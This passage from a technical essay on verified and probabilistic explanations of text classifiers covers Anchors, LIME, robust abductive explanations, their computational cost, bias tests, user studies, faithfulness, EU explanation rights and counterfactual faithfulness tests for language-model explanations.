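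They also tried an algorithm that looks for the largest set of words that can all vary together without flipping the decision. The remaining words are the explanation. The algorithm searches the possible sets as a tree and skips branches that cannot contain a larger set than the best found so far. The table gives the algorithms' running times in seconds for five texts, with a limit of two hours.

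| Text | Hitting sets | Hitting sets with few-word flips | Largest free set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| insanely hilarious! | 88 | 9 | 48 |
| this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected | 115 | 10 | 0.4 |
| this one is baaaaad movie! | over 7,200 | 79 | 0.8 |
| a tweet about a day spent doing chores | over 7,200 | 1,521 | 0.4 |
| a misspelt tweet asking for a reply | over 7,200 | 159 | 931 |

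The few-word flips helped in every case, but neither of the two better methods was always faster. Text length is a poor guide to running time, since the third method took over 100 times as long on the shortest text as on the nine-word review.

### Repairing an anchor

La Malfa and colleagues repair a failing anchor by keeping its words and adding as few others as possible. They run the same search for the smallest robust set, but only among sets that contain the anchor. For the anchor *superb*, the repair adds *thin* and *plot*. They show results for three film reviews, including "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected".

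The repaired explanation always holds, but it can be longer than necessary. Suppose the anchor in the variant is *plot*. Adding either *thin* or *acting* makes it robust, although *thin* would have been enough without *plot*. Anchors sometimes includes words that the classifier ignores, and the repair keeps them. XPlainer, the tool Ignatiev and colleagues built for boosted trees, can also shorten an explanation by removing features the guarantee doesn't need.

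Robust explanations can also help with debugging. One of La Malfa and colleagues' networks wrongly classified the *dreadful* review as negative. They concluded from the robust explanation that the network did not recognise *not* and *dreadful* as a double negation and took *not* as a sign of a negative review.

### Testing for bias by forbidding words

A classifier's decision about the sentiment of a film review should not depend on the director's name. La Malfa and colleagues call a decision biased if replacing only protected words, such as this name, can flip it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every robust explanation includes at least one protected word.

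The proof has two steps. If a robust explanation contains no protected word, then all the protected words are free to change, so changing them cannot flip the decision. Conversely, if no change to the protected words flips the decision, then all the other words together form a robust explanation that contains no protected word.

The test for bias takes much less computation than finding the smallest explanation, because the verifier fixes every unprotected word and searches only once for a flip. Finding a protected word in a single robust explanation is not enough to show bias. In the variant, *plot* and *acting* form a robust explanation, but replacing *plot* alone never flips the decision, and another explanation, *thin*, does not include *plot*.

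La Malfa and colleagues found biased decisions in a network that read ten words of each review and was 80% accurate. In one case, the protected words were names in "Austin Powers in Goldmember has the right stuff for silly". Another review began with the names of Salma Hayek and Julie Taymor.

These examples are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. Each name could take any value in a box around its nearest words, 27 of them in the first example and 375 in the second. Such a large box may contain strongly negative words as well as names, and points that match no word. Replacing a name with an insult could reasonably change the sentiment. A better test would allow only other names as replacements, which the same method can do if the perturbation set is a list.

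### What the guarantee costs

Allowing more changes can make the smallest robust explanation longer but never shorter, because all the old counterexamples remain. La Malfa and colleagues measured the effect by letting each word's embedding move within a ball of radius ε:

| ε | Words in the explanation | Time, largest free set | Time, hitting sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 5 ± 5 | 8 ± 8 s | 64 ± 64 s |
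| 0.05 | 5.5 ± 4.5 | 176 ± 176 s | 340 ± 335 s |
| 0.1 | 7.5 ± 2.5 | 2,540 ± 2,539 s | 3,563 ± 3,536 s |

Increasing the radius tenfold made the faster method about 300 times slower. In every row of timings, the spread is nearly as large as the average, so the time for a particular text may be far from the average. The largest network for which explanations could be computed took 100 words of each review as input and had fewer than 20,000 parameters.

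Theory suggests that faster computers alone will not solve this. The table lists the difficulty of four related tasks in the worst case.

| Task | Difficulty |
| --- | --- |
| Find a counterexample to one explanation of a ReLU network | NP-complete |
| Find a guaranteed explanation without a spare feature | one such search per feature |
| Find the smallest guaranteed explanation | hard for Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP |
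| Decide whether an explanation of a given size reaches a given precision | NPᴾᴾ-complete for general circuits |

The third task is harder than the first because the program must find a set of features that preserves the class under every possible change to the others. Ignatiev and colleagues note that this can require exponentially many calls to the solver. Accepting an explanation close to the smallest doesn't help in general, since Blanc and colleagues report that even a rough approximation is just as hard for general circuits. The fourth task also requires counting how many inputs keep their class, not just checking whether one flips.

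These are worst-case results, and some kinds of model are much easier in practice. XPlainer's running times on boosted trees were generally comparable to those of LIME and Anchors.

### When the list is too long to read

Guaranteed explanations can be too long to help a reader. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) computed abductive explanations for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. On *ionosphere*, a dataset with 34 features, the average explanation included 21.5 of them. Izza and colleagues had acknowledged in earlier work that guaranteed explanations can be too long for a human decision maker to take in even for single decision trees, which many people consider easy to interpret.

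Even a long explanation is informative about the classifier. The smallest robust explanation of the "gorgeously elaborate" review at ε = 0.1 contains all ten words, so the decision can flip if any one of them is left out of the explanation and allowed to change. Moving the embedding of a single *of* by at most 0.1 can flip it, although there may be no actual word that close.

The list of ten words shows that the network is fragile around this phrase, but it doesn't rank the words or distinguish *gorgeously* from *of*, so it would be a mistake to read all ten as reasons for a positive review. A sentence saying that a tiny change to any word can flip the decision would be more informative than the list.

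Some guaranteed explanations are shorter. La Malfa and colleagues found theirs generally short and consistent with the predicted sentiment, especially for more accurate networks and those that read longer texts. Explanations for weaker networks sometimes included words such as *film* and *and*. These may still describe the classifier correctly, because a poor classifier can depend on irrelevant words.

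### Accepting a small chance of failure

Allowing a few exceptions can make an explanation much shorter. Blanc and colleagues note that it is easy to construct classifiers for which one feature is enough for 99% of inputs, while a full guarantee requires every feature.

Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this on the *adult* income data. Explanations that guaranteed the decision needed an average of 4.3 of the 11 features. When only two features were fixed, the classifier gave the same answer for an average of 95% of realistic inputs.

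Their method allows at most k features and chooses those that give the highest expected prediction. This is the classifier's average output over realistic inputs that share the chosen features. The average is much easier to compute than the exact probability that the class stays the same, and it gives a lower bound on that probability:

P(same class) > (EP − T) / (U − T)

EP is the expected prediction, T is the threshold for a positive decision and U is the highest output possible with the named features fixed. If EP is 0.9, T is 0.5 and U is 1, the class stays the same for more than 80% of inputs. If 20% or more of the outputs fell below 0.5, the average would be less than 0.9 even if all the others were 1.

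Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva instead set a required precision and drop features as long as the explanation still reaches it. They count all combinations of feature values as equally likely. For random forests, with a required precision of 0.95, the savings varied widely:

| Dataset | All features | Guaranteed explanation | Probabilistic explanation | Average precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
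| ionosphere | 34 | 21.5 | 2.9 | 0.96 |
| german | 21 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 0.97 |
| recidivism | 15 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 0.97 |
| parity5+5 | 10 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 0.99 |

The last row probably shows a problem in which almost every relevant feature is essential. Parity depends on whether a count is odd or even, so changing any feature included in the count reverses the answer.

Dropping features one at a time is less reliable here than for full guarantees, because adding a word to the explanation can lower its precision. Suppose *superb* and *acting* score +1 each, *thin* scores −1, and each word outside the explanation has a 50% chance of changing to a word that scores 0. If the explanation contains only *superb*, the answer stays positive in three out of four cases. Adding *thin* keeps its negative score from changing, so the answer stays positive in only half the cases.

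Izza and colleagues call an explanation locally minimal if dropping any one feature takes it below the required precision. Dropping two features together may still leave it precise enough, but the researchers accept locally minimal explanations because checking every subset would take too long. In earlier tests on decision trees, 99.8% of the explanations found this way had no smaller subset that was precise enough.

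A weaker guarantee can take longer to compute than a full one. Izza and colleagues also tested binarised networks, whose weights and internal signals are all +1 or −1, on pairs of handwritten digits. For zeros and eights, a fully guaranteed explanation contained 28.8 pixels on average and took half a second to compute. Lowering the required precision to 0.99 reduced the explanation to 10.1 pixels but took 345 seconds, and 11 of the 100 attempts ran out of time. The extra time went into estimating how many inputs keep their class.

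For random forests, sampling saved time but gives only a stated confidence that the precision is within a small margin of the required level. Anchors gives much the same kind of guarantee.

Blanc and colleagues avoid the worst-case difficulty by not explaining every input. Their algorithm follows a path through a decision tree that approximates the classifier, without building the whole tree. At each step, it adds the feature that best keeps the answer stable when the other features change at random. At the end, it tests the explanation on random inputs and returns nothing if the answer flips on too many of them.

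They prove that this works for at least a chosen share of inputs, in a polynomial number of steps. The length of the explanation depends on how many features the classifier needs on average for a full guarantee, not on the total number of features. They also show that the greedy search in Anchors, by contrast, can return a large share of all the features even when two are enough on average.

The proof assumes that every feature has two values and that all combinations are equally likely. Text meets these assumptions only if each word is either present or missing, with equal probability. This is close to the default method in Anchors and has the same weakness, because it never substitutes another word, such as *storyline*.

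All these methods can measure the probability of a flip better than Anchors does, but they still allow flips. If *storyline* appears in 2.5% of the altered copies that keep *superb*, an explanation of *superb* alone again passes at 0.95. The methods can also allow many flips. An explanation that names three of the 34 *ionosphere* features leaves out 31. Even if each of these had only two possible values, a precision of 0.96 would allow about 86 million inputs with a different class.

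### How large a model can be

Most recent progress for neural networks with ordinary weights is on images. Earlier methods, such as Wu and colleagues' VeriX (2023), run one check on the full network for every input feature. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, speed this up by first running the checks on a smaller network. They build it by merging units that behave similarly and widening the output into a range that always includes the original network's output. If the named features guarantee the decision in the smaller network, they also guarantee it in the original.

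When a check fails on the smaller network, the program tries the counterexample on the original network. If the decision flips there too, the feature must stay in the explanation. Otherwise, the program splits some of the merged units and repeats the check.

Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has three inputs and two classes, fixing only the third input and letting the other two vary. The most reduced network gives ranges of 4 to 28 for the first class and 17 to 59 for the second, which overlap. Splitting one unit off again narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55. The second class now always scores higher, so the third input alone is a guaranteed explanation.

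The method was tested on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). Pixels outside the explanation could vary only within a fixed distance of their original values. The table shows the average time per explanation and how often Anchors' explanations held under every allowed change.

| Images | Full network | Merged units | Anchors | Anchors' explanations that held |
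| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 0.56 s | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31 min | 20 min | 1.17 s | 3% |
| GTSRB | 6.5 h | 2.8 h | 0.14 s | 17% |

Merging units roughly halved the time, but a guaranteed explanation still took hundreds to tens of thousands of times as long to compute as an anchor. The explanations were also large. With a limit of 100 seconds per image, those for MNIST included an average of 204 of the 784 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard method. Either program can stop early and still return a valid guarantee, but the list will be longer.

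Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models. They mention that self-explaining networks, which supply an explanation with each prediction, can also reduce the computation needed. But these networks need special training, so they cannot explain an existing classifier.

Transformers are the type of network behind BERT and today's large language models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks only their circuits, which are small parts of a network that carry out a particular task. A solver can test whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a simple reference program on every input in a stated range, or whether changes irrelevant to the task affect the circuit's answer. When a circuit is too hard to translate into constraints, the solver checks a simpler description of it instead. The paper expressly does not aim to verify whole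 language models, so a proof about a circuit does not guarantee that the full model's decision will survive every change to the left-out words.

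## What such an explanation is evidence of

If a change to the left-out words can flip a decision, it is tempting to conclude that the explanation was wrong. The argument has three steps:

1. The explanation is a claim that the named words account for the decision.
2. A change to the other words flips the decision, although every named word stays in place.
3. The explanation therefore misstates how the classifier reached its decision.

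Anyone who can run the classifier can check step 2, provided the counterexample is a real text. Step 1 is less clear, because "account for" could mean that the named words influenced the decision, that they are usually enough to produce it, or that they are enough whatever the other words are. A single flip contradicts only the last of these.

Marques-Silva, who holds Anchors to that last claim, concludes that anchors that fail it can mislead people by overlooking critical features.

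### A word can matter without being enough

The word *superb* can be a cause of the positive decision about "the plot is thin but the acting is superb" even though it is not enough for a positive decision when *storyline* replaces *plot*. Similarly, turning a key can cause a door to open even though the door would have stayed shut if it had also been bolted.

The counterexample is consistent with LIME's weight for *superb*. With *storyline* in the text, the word scores sum to −0.5. If we also delete *superb*, the sum falls by 3 to −3.5, and 3 is exactly the weight LIME gave the word in the original review. To refute that weight, we would need a case where deleting *superb* changes the output by a different amount.

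A flip in the classifier's decision refutes the claim that the words left out of the explanation don't matter. The informal description of an anchor includes this claim, but the formal one doesn't, and LIME never tests it.

A flip can also prove that at least one of the changed words belongs to an abductive explanation. Marques-Silva defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features that can flip the decision when they change. He reports a theorem that a feature belongs to at least one contrastive explanation if and only if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. The same reasoning works when each word has only a few allowed replacements.

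In the film review, *plot* is a contrastive explanation by itself, meaning that changing this one word can flip the decision. The counterexample therefore proves that an explanation listing only *superb* omits a word the decision depends on.

When a counterexample changes many words at once, a program has to check that changing fewer of them wouldn't flip the decision before anyone faults the explanation for leaving out a particular word.

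So the argument supports a weaker conclusion than step 3. A flip shows that the decision depends on more than the named words, but everything the explainer reported about those words may still be correct.

### When the classifier is at fault

Another reply is that the explainer worked correctly and the fault is in the classifier. A good classifier would not give *storyline* a score of −2.5, and if a classifier is brittle enough, no method could find a short, robust list of words.

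This defence of the explainer is fair, but it doesn't help the reader. People who ask why a classifier called a review positive often want to know whether to trust it. For them, the most useful fact is that replacing another word with a harmless synonym would have reversed the decision, and the explanation *superb* doesn't show that.

Anchors does sometimes show that a decision is fragile. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a man earns more than $50,000 a year, with a probability of only 0.57. Almost any change to his record flips the prediction, and the anchor lists nine of his 12 features, including his age, race, occupation and country. They acknowledge that readers can learn little about the model from such a rule except that the case is close to the decision boundary, which is what a reader needs to know here.

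The anchor has nine conditions because this way of altering the record often flips the decision. When replacements that flip the decision are rare, as *storyline* is among 20 neighbours of *plot*, the anchor stays short and doesn't reveal the fragility. A short anchor is therefore evidence that flips are uncommon in the altered copies, but not that the classifier is sound.

### Whether explanations help people predict the classifier

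A defender of short explanations can also argue that people only need to know what a classifier will usually do. Ribeiro and colleagues judge explanations by this standard. They define human precision as the share of people's confident predictions about the model that are correct, and argue that people who are often confidently wrong don't understand the model.

They tested this with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students predicted what models would decide about income and reoffending, and how another model would answer questions about a photo. For the first two tasks, they saw ten of the model's predictions without explanations and then predicted its decisions on ten new cases. They did the same after seeing one LIME explanation or one anchor, and again after seeing a second. For the photos, they predicted the answers to 20 questions before and after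 seeing explanations.

The students could choose "I don't know", and Ribeiro and colleagues told them to predict only when they were very confident. The table shows how many questions they answered, and how many of those answers were right, before any explanation and after the first round.

| Task | Right: no explanation | Right: LIME | Right: anchor | Answered: no explanation | Answered: LIME | Answered: anchor |
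| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 54.8% | 68.3% | 100.0% | 79.6% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Reoffending | 83.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 63.5% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| First photo | 61.5% | 57.5% | 93.0% | 39.8% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Second photo | 68.4% | 76.3% | 98.9% | 30.8% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

Students who saw an anchor were almost always right when they answered. They took 13 seconds per income prediction, compared with 28.5 seconds for students who saw a LIME explanation. In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors.

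But students answered far fewer questions with anchors. Multiplying the share of questions they answered by the share of those answers that were correct gives a rough figure for correct predictions among all the questions. For income, it is about 43% with an anchor, 61% with LIME and 44% with no explanation. For reoffending, the figures are about 24%, 54% and 53%. The anchors helped students avoid mistakes, mainly by showing them when the rule did not apply, but did not help them predict more decisions correctly.

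The results after two explanations are less consistent. For income, LIME's precision rose to 89.9% and Anchors' fell to 87.4%. For reoffending, LIME's precision fell from 98.1% to 72.9%. Only about half the students saw each type of explanation for each task, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

The study supports the defence based on typical behaviour, at least for records in a table. When Anchors alters a record, it keeps the named features and takes the rest from a real record, so its 95% threshold applies to the kind of case the students saw. In a separate test on three tabular datasets, Ribeiro and colleagues applied each anchor to every test record that matched it. The average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%. However, exact checks of anchors for other models on similar data found counterexamples to most of the anchors checked.

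However, each of those anchors applied, on average, to only 1.1% to 28.6% of the test records, depending on the dataset and model. For one of the models on the reoffending data, ten anchors chosen to overlap as little as possible together covered about half the records.

None of these tasks was text classification. Answering questions about photos comes closest, because the anchors are words in the question. One anchor was the single word *What*, which showed that the model would answer "dog" to many different questions about the same picture.

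### A stricter study with film reviews

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested LIME, Anchors and three other methods on film reviews and income records. They collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They measured each student's accuracy on the same questions, first without explanations and then with them.

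The students took two kinds of test. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples of the classifier's decisions and predicted its decisions on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the classifier's decision and an edited version of the input, and predicted the decision on the edited version. They then saw an explanation of the original decision and predicted again.

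The test was harder than the one for Anchors for two reasons. The students had to answer every question, so a method could not score well just because its explanations rarely applied. Hase and Bansal also included equal numbers of correct and incorrect decisions. Their film-review classifier was right 81% of the time, so without this balance, a student who could judge a review's sentiment might have done well by assuming the classifier was right.

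The table shows the change in accuracy after the explanations, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Film reviews | Income records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| Change with LIME | +1.0 (−8.6 to +10.6) | +11.3 (+2.4 to +20.1) |
| Change with Anchors | +1.7 (−7.7 to +11.1) | +5.0 (−3.6 to +13.6) |

LIME helped with the income records. For film reviews, neither method produced a clear improvement, but the intervals are wide enough to include a gain of about ten points or a similar loss.

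One question shows how an explanation can fail to help a reader. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive and the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", negative. The anchor was *bittersweet*, which the edit had removed, so the rule no longer applied and gave the students no information about the edited version's label.

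LIME's list of five words included the three that changed, but each had a weight below 0.04, compared with a baseline of 0.91. The students had no reason to expect a flip from such small weights. LIME measures the effect of deleting words, but in this case other words replaced them. Across all the methods, only seven of 13 answers were right.

The edited reviews also limit what we can conclude from the study about typical behaviour. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that many of them are reviews no real reviewer would write, and they chose the edits so that half would flip the decision. An explanation that works well for ordinary reviews could work badly for these. But anyone defending short explanations for text needs evidence that they help people predict decisions on ordinary texts, and neither study provides it.

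The students rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a decision on a scale from 1 to 7. For film reviews, LIME averaged 4.8 and Anchors 3.9. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who rated an explanation more highly were more likely to predict the next decision correctly.

Explanations may fail to help people because they contain too little information or because people have trouble using it. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) test only the information, by replacing the human participants in a user study with a machine-learning model. The model, which they call an agent, receives what a participant would see and learns to answer the same questions. If it does no better with explanations than without them, the explanations probably contain little that would help a person.

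Chen and colleagues report that their results with agents support Hase and Bansal's findings about which explanations are useful. They intend the agents to help choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests. Agents have none of the biases that affect human judgement, and Chen and colleagues warn that small differences between agents may not carry over to people.

### Useful explanations and faithful ones

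Even a clear gain in a user study would not show that an explanation matches what the classifier computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine an explainer that highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust decisions with sensible-looking highlights, so they perform better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its decisions.

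Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to assess a prediction that someone will reoffend.

Researchers often test faithfulness by treating the explanation as a small model and comparing its predictions with the classifier's. An anchor can be treated this way because it predicts the same class for every text that contains its words. Each counterexample is a text on which the anchor and the classifier disagree. If faithfulness means perfect agreement, one counterexample disproves it, which is the missing premise between steps 2 and 3 of the argument.

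Jacovi and Goldberg call such disproofs unproductive. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will disagree with the model somewhere. They therefore expect nearly every method to fail a strict test. They want instead to measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, so that users can decide whether it is faithful enough.

This is a good reason not to reject LIME or Anchors over a single flip, but a weaker reason to ignore the flip when judging one explanation. A user who learns that *storyline* reverses the decision knows something specific about this classifier that they could not learn from an average score for the method. An anchor's precision already measures how often the decision holds, but only when words are changed by the procedure used to compute that precision.

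A robust explanation meets the strict test within its perturbation set because no text in that set contradicts it. But it still describes only the classifier's inputs and outputs, and doesn't show how the classifier calculates one from the other.

The film review illustrates the difference. The three allowed replacements give eight possible texts, and the classifier labels only the original positive. A second program could store the original review and answer "positive" only for texts that match it word for word. It would give the same eight answers as the classifier that adds up scores.

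| | Adds up word scores | Compares with a stored review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original review | positive | positive |
| The other seven texts | negative | negative |
| Smallest robust explanation | *plot*, *thin*, *superb* | *plot*, *thin*, *superb* |

The explanation is correct for both programs, although the first scores the words and the second has memorised a sentence. The programs can give different answers on texts outside the set of eight. For example, if the review began with *this* instead of *the*, and *this* also scored 0, the first program would still answer "positive" but the second would answer "negative".

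Two programs can also agree on every possible input and still compute their answers differently. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, much of the literature assumes that models with the same predictions use the same reasoning. Under that assumption the difference doesn't matter, but without it, researchers can't establish how a model reasoned only by changing the input and observing the class. They have to examine the network's internal calculations.

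### Explanations as proof to someone else

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) consider cases where the person who makes an explanation and the person who reads it have conflicting interests. For example, a bank that rejects a loan application may have to explain the decision to an applicant who wants to contest it. The bank then has a reason to choose an explanation that is hard to challenge.

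A model's provider can often choose among conflicting explanations without stating anything false. Bordt and colleagues applied four explainers to the same decision about the same person, made by a model trained on income data. SHAP gave a large share of the credit to the first of the 12 features, while DiCE gave the ninth feature the highest rank. They argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for its decision, so no one can check these answers against it. The provider can choose the explainer, its settings and sometimes its comparison data.

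The owner of the invented classifier has a similar choice. Each of the four explanations in the table is correct by the standards of the method that produced it.

| Method | Explanation of the positive decision |
| --- | --- |
| LIME, by deletion | *superb* +3, *thin* −1 |
| LIME, by replacement | *thin* +3, *plot* +2.5, *superb* +2.5 |
| Anchors, with UNK | *superb* |
| Smallest robust explanation | *plot*, *thin*, *superb* |

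If *plot* were an applicant's postcode instead of a word in a film review, a lender would have good reason to prefer one of the two explanations that leave it out. A dishonest provider can go further and build a model so that LIME shows harmless features instead of the ones that determine the model's decisions.

European law gives people some rights to an explanation. Bordt and colleagues found no general right to one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, and wrote that the Court of Justice of the European Union would have to settle what the regulation requires for automated decisions. The court answered part of that question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment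 by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let them understand and challenge the decision. The central passage, quoted by the data-protection site datenschutz-notizen, requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A legal summary, Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, adds that this means an explanation instead of the algorithm itself. Where trade secrets conflict with disclosure, the summary refers to closed proceedings.

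A list of named words or features seems a poor fit for that standard. LIME's linear model is not the procedure that produced the decision, and the classifier may never apply an anchor's rule.

The list is also of limited use for challenging a refusal. Suppose an anchor contains a low income and a short employment history. The applicant can check those two facts, but a wrong address could also have caused the refusal, and the applicant would not know from the list to check it. With a robust explanation, the applicant would know that no allowed correction to the other facts could reverse the decision while those two stay the same. Even a robust explanation would not show that the criteria were fair or lawful.

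A counterexample may be more useful to the applicant than the list. "You would have received the loan with a different address" gives the applicant a fact to dispute and a reason to question the lender's criteria. But many changes can flip a decision, and a provider who chooses which one to disclose can again choose the least embarrassing.

The EU's AI Act, which was still a draft when Bordt and colleagues wrote, now includes a separate right to an explanation in Article 86. If an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Named features might help describe those elements, but they don't show the system's role, such as whether a member of staff reviewed its output.

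An explanation that a company chooses for itself is weak evidence in a dispute, even if it is accurate. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner with access to a model usually does better to test its decisions directly. An examiner could search for counterexamples by changing only the postcode in many applications and counting how many decisions flip, without needing the company's explanation. If the examiner could also inspect the model's parameters, and the model were small enough, they might be able to use a verifier to prove that no allowed change of postcode flips a particular decision.

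### What to state beside the named words

Readers could judge a short explanation much better if it came with three more pieces of information: the changes that the explainer tested, how it sampled them, and any counterexample that a separate search found. For the film review, a report could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Named words | *superb* |
| Claim | usually enough for "positive" |
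| Changes tested by Anchors | UNK in place of any other word |
| Sampling | all 256 copies that keep *superb*; none flipped |
| Separate search | *storyline* for *plot*, *dreadful* for *thin*, or both |
| Counterexamples | *storyline* (same meaning), *dreadful* (harsher), both together |

The first four rows alone would make the explanation look perfect, and only the last two reveal the flips.

When Anchors draws a sample instead of trying every copy, the report should give the number of copies, the precision threshold and the allowed risk of a sampling error. For LIME, it should give the number of copies, the kernel width, the limit on the number of words and the fit of the linear model. Both methods can give different answers when rerun, so the report should also state whether the named words stayed the same over several runs.

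Anyone who reports finding no counterexample should say how they checked. A verifier may have proved that none exists, a program may have tried every allowed text, or a search may have stopped after a minute, and these justify very different levels of confidence. The report should also state whether the search used real words or points in the embedding space. If a counterexample is found, a person should read it to judge whether it keeps the meaning of the original.

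A basic search adds little computation. Trying 20 neighbours for each of 30 left-out words, one word at a time, runs the classifier 600 times, compared with 5,000 times for LIME by default. This search would find *storyline*, but it would miss any flip that needs two replacements at once.

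## The same test on explanations written by language models

A language model can label a text and then write a sentence or two explaining why. Like the lists from LIME and Anchors, this local, post-hoc explanation leaves out most of the text, so researchers can look for a change that flips the label but that the explanation doesn't mention.

### Inserting a word and reading the new explanation

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced the counterfactual test. One of their tasks asks whether a second sentence follows from a first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second is "A tall person in a suit". The test has four steps:

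1. The model labels the pair and explains the label. Here it answered "neutral" because "Not all men are tall."
2. An editing program tries inserting words until the label changes. Adding *blue* before *suit* changed it to "contradiction".
3. The model explains the new label. It wrote "A man is not a tall person."
4. If the new explanation contains none of the inserted words, it counts as unfaithful. This one fails because it doesn't mention *blue*.

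The model's new answer is correct, since a black suit is not blue, but the explanation it generated has nothing to do with colour.

The editing program is a second network, trained to fill gaps in a text so that the text fits a chosen label. It tried four suggestions at each of four random positions. Atanasova and colleagues also tried random adjectives and adverbs in the same way. The table combines the results of both searches and gives the range over four ways of training T5-base, a small language model. The other two tasks are answering common-sense questions with three options (CoS-E) and picking the sentence that defies common sense (ComVE).

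| Task | Texts where a flip was found | Flips not mentioned | Unmentioned flips, as a share of all texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

These figures are a historical baseline, because T5-base is far smaller than today's models and learned to explain by imitating human-written examples. Trying more insertions would probably raise the figures in the last column, and Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading them as an overall rate of unfaithfulness.

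### What carries over from LIME and Anchors

As with LIME and Anchors, a feature that the explanation doesn't mention can decide the outcome. But unlike the robustness test, which checks the explanation of the original text, the insertion test checks a new explanation written after the change.

An explanation of the new answer can pass the test even when the explanation of the original answer failed. When *storyline* replaces *plot* in the film review, the answer becomes negative. LIME, limited to two words, would explain this answer with *superb* (+3) and *storyline* (−2.5). Anchors, with UNK replacement, would give *storyline* and *thin*. Both explanations include *storyline*, the word that caused the flip.

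A program cannot directly apply the robustness test to a prose explanation, because the explanation doesn't list which words to keep in place. "Not all men are tall" presumably refers to *tall* and *person*, but it could also depend on *man* in the first sentence. Without a list of words, nobody can say which altered texts the explanation covers, so it has no precision in the sense used for anchors, and a verifier has no exact claim to prove.

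The test needs a definition of "mention", because an explanation can paraphrase the inserted word or bring it up only to dismiss it. Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 cases by hand and found no paraphrases, so a plain word search was good enough for their models. A word search is less reliable for models that write more freely.

### Weighing mentions by the size of the effect

A model can pass the insertion test perfectly by repeating the whole input as its explanation. The explanation then always contains the inserted word but does not show which words mattered. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out this loophole in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. They also point out that the test counts only flips, so an insertion that moves a label's probability from 49% to 51% can count as decisive, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% does not.

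They therefore measure the total change in the model's probabilities:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

where P(c) and Q(c) are the probabilities of class c before and after the insertion. In one example, the text says that four horses are pulling a carriage, and the model must judge the claim that the horses are scrawny. Inserting *joyous* before *horses* in the text lowers "neutral" from 75.0% to 4.9% and raises "contradiction" from 23.6% to 94.4%, so the TVD is about 0.70. The new explanation says that the horses are joyous and so not scrawny, which mentions the insertion.

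The score, called the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), is the correlation between the TVD and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. It is at most 1, and it is 0 if mentions are unrelated to impact. Repeating the input in the explanation no longer raises the score, because the explanation then mentions every word regardless of its effect.

The two scores can rank tasks in opposite orders. The table gives the results for the largest Llama 2 model (70 billion parameters) when it explained its answers after giving them. ECQA is a set of common-sense questions with five options each.

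| Task | Flips not mentioned | CCT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA looks best on the original test and worst on the new one. Its explanations tend to repeat large parts of the question, so they mention insertions whether or not the insertions affected the answer.

### Results for newer models

Correlation also has a weakness, as Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) show in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. Random insertions rarely change a capable model's answer. On ComVE, only 1.4% changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters. When changes are this rare, mentioning a word that has no effect lowers the correlation more than omitting one that changes the answer, so the measure favours short explanations.

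Their replacement, F-AUROC, compares how often explanations mention insertions that flip the answer with how often they mention insertions that don't. They ask each model for explanations of different lengths, plot the two rates for each length and measure the area under the resulting curve. An area of 0.5 means that mentions carry no information about which insertions flip the answer, and an area of 1 means that they separate the two kinds of insertion perfectly.

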